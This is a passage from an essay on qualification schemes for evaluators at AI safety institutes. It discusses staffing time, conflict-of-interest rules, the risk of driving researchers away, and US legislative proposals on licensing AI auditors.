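Running the scheme would take about 54 working days a year, or 2 percent of the 2,640 that 12 people work, though much of that time would fall on the three leads. Nine people taking two exercises each would use 18 days, writing two new exercises would take 20, and four boards at four days each would take 16. Institutes could reduce the total by sharing exercises.

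Conflict-of-interest rules cause more delays in a team this small. If one of the three leads has recently left a laboratory, she shouldn't work on its models. The other two must then both sign before one of those models can go online, and if either is on holiday, the test has to wait. The institute therefore needs an agreement to borrow a lead at short notice.

### Would qualifications drive away the best researchers?

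A researcher who can choose between an AI company and an institute may not want to take an examination in work she is already known for. Every extra step in hiring also gives a company more time to make her an offer. And since nobody has shown that qualification makes nuclear inspectors notice more problems, an institute might lose good people for no benefit.

These are strong reasons not to copy the NRC's full programme. If evaluators typically stayed for three years, a two-year qualification would leave one year of independent work, while the example's three-month route would leave 33 months. The institute in the example also hires people before it examines them, requires no particular degree, and could let an experienced recruit take the board's examination in her first month. A brilliant researcher who refuses to be examined can still invent new tests, as long as someone else signs the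 results and decides whether a model goes online. A practical test may even help people with unusual backgrounds, who would do worse if managers judged them by their degrees.

The objection is more serious when a government makes a qualification compulsory for everyone. The FRONTIER Act would let an official license the organisations that assess AI companies, according to WLRN. Senator Maria Cantwell's proposals would give "qualified testers and auditors" access to models, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends certificates at several levels, with endorsements for specialities. If officials define "qualified" by a fixed syllabus before anyone knows what makes a good evaluator, they could shut out self-taught researchers and keep outdated methods in use for years.

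An institute can first test an examination on a few evaluators whose work it already trusts. If they miss the planted flaws as often as new recruits do, the institute should change the examination before anyone's authority depends on it.
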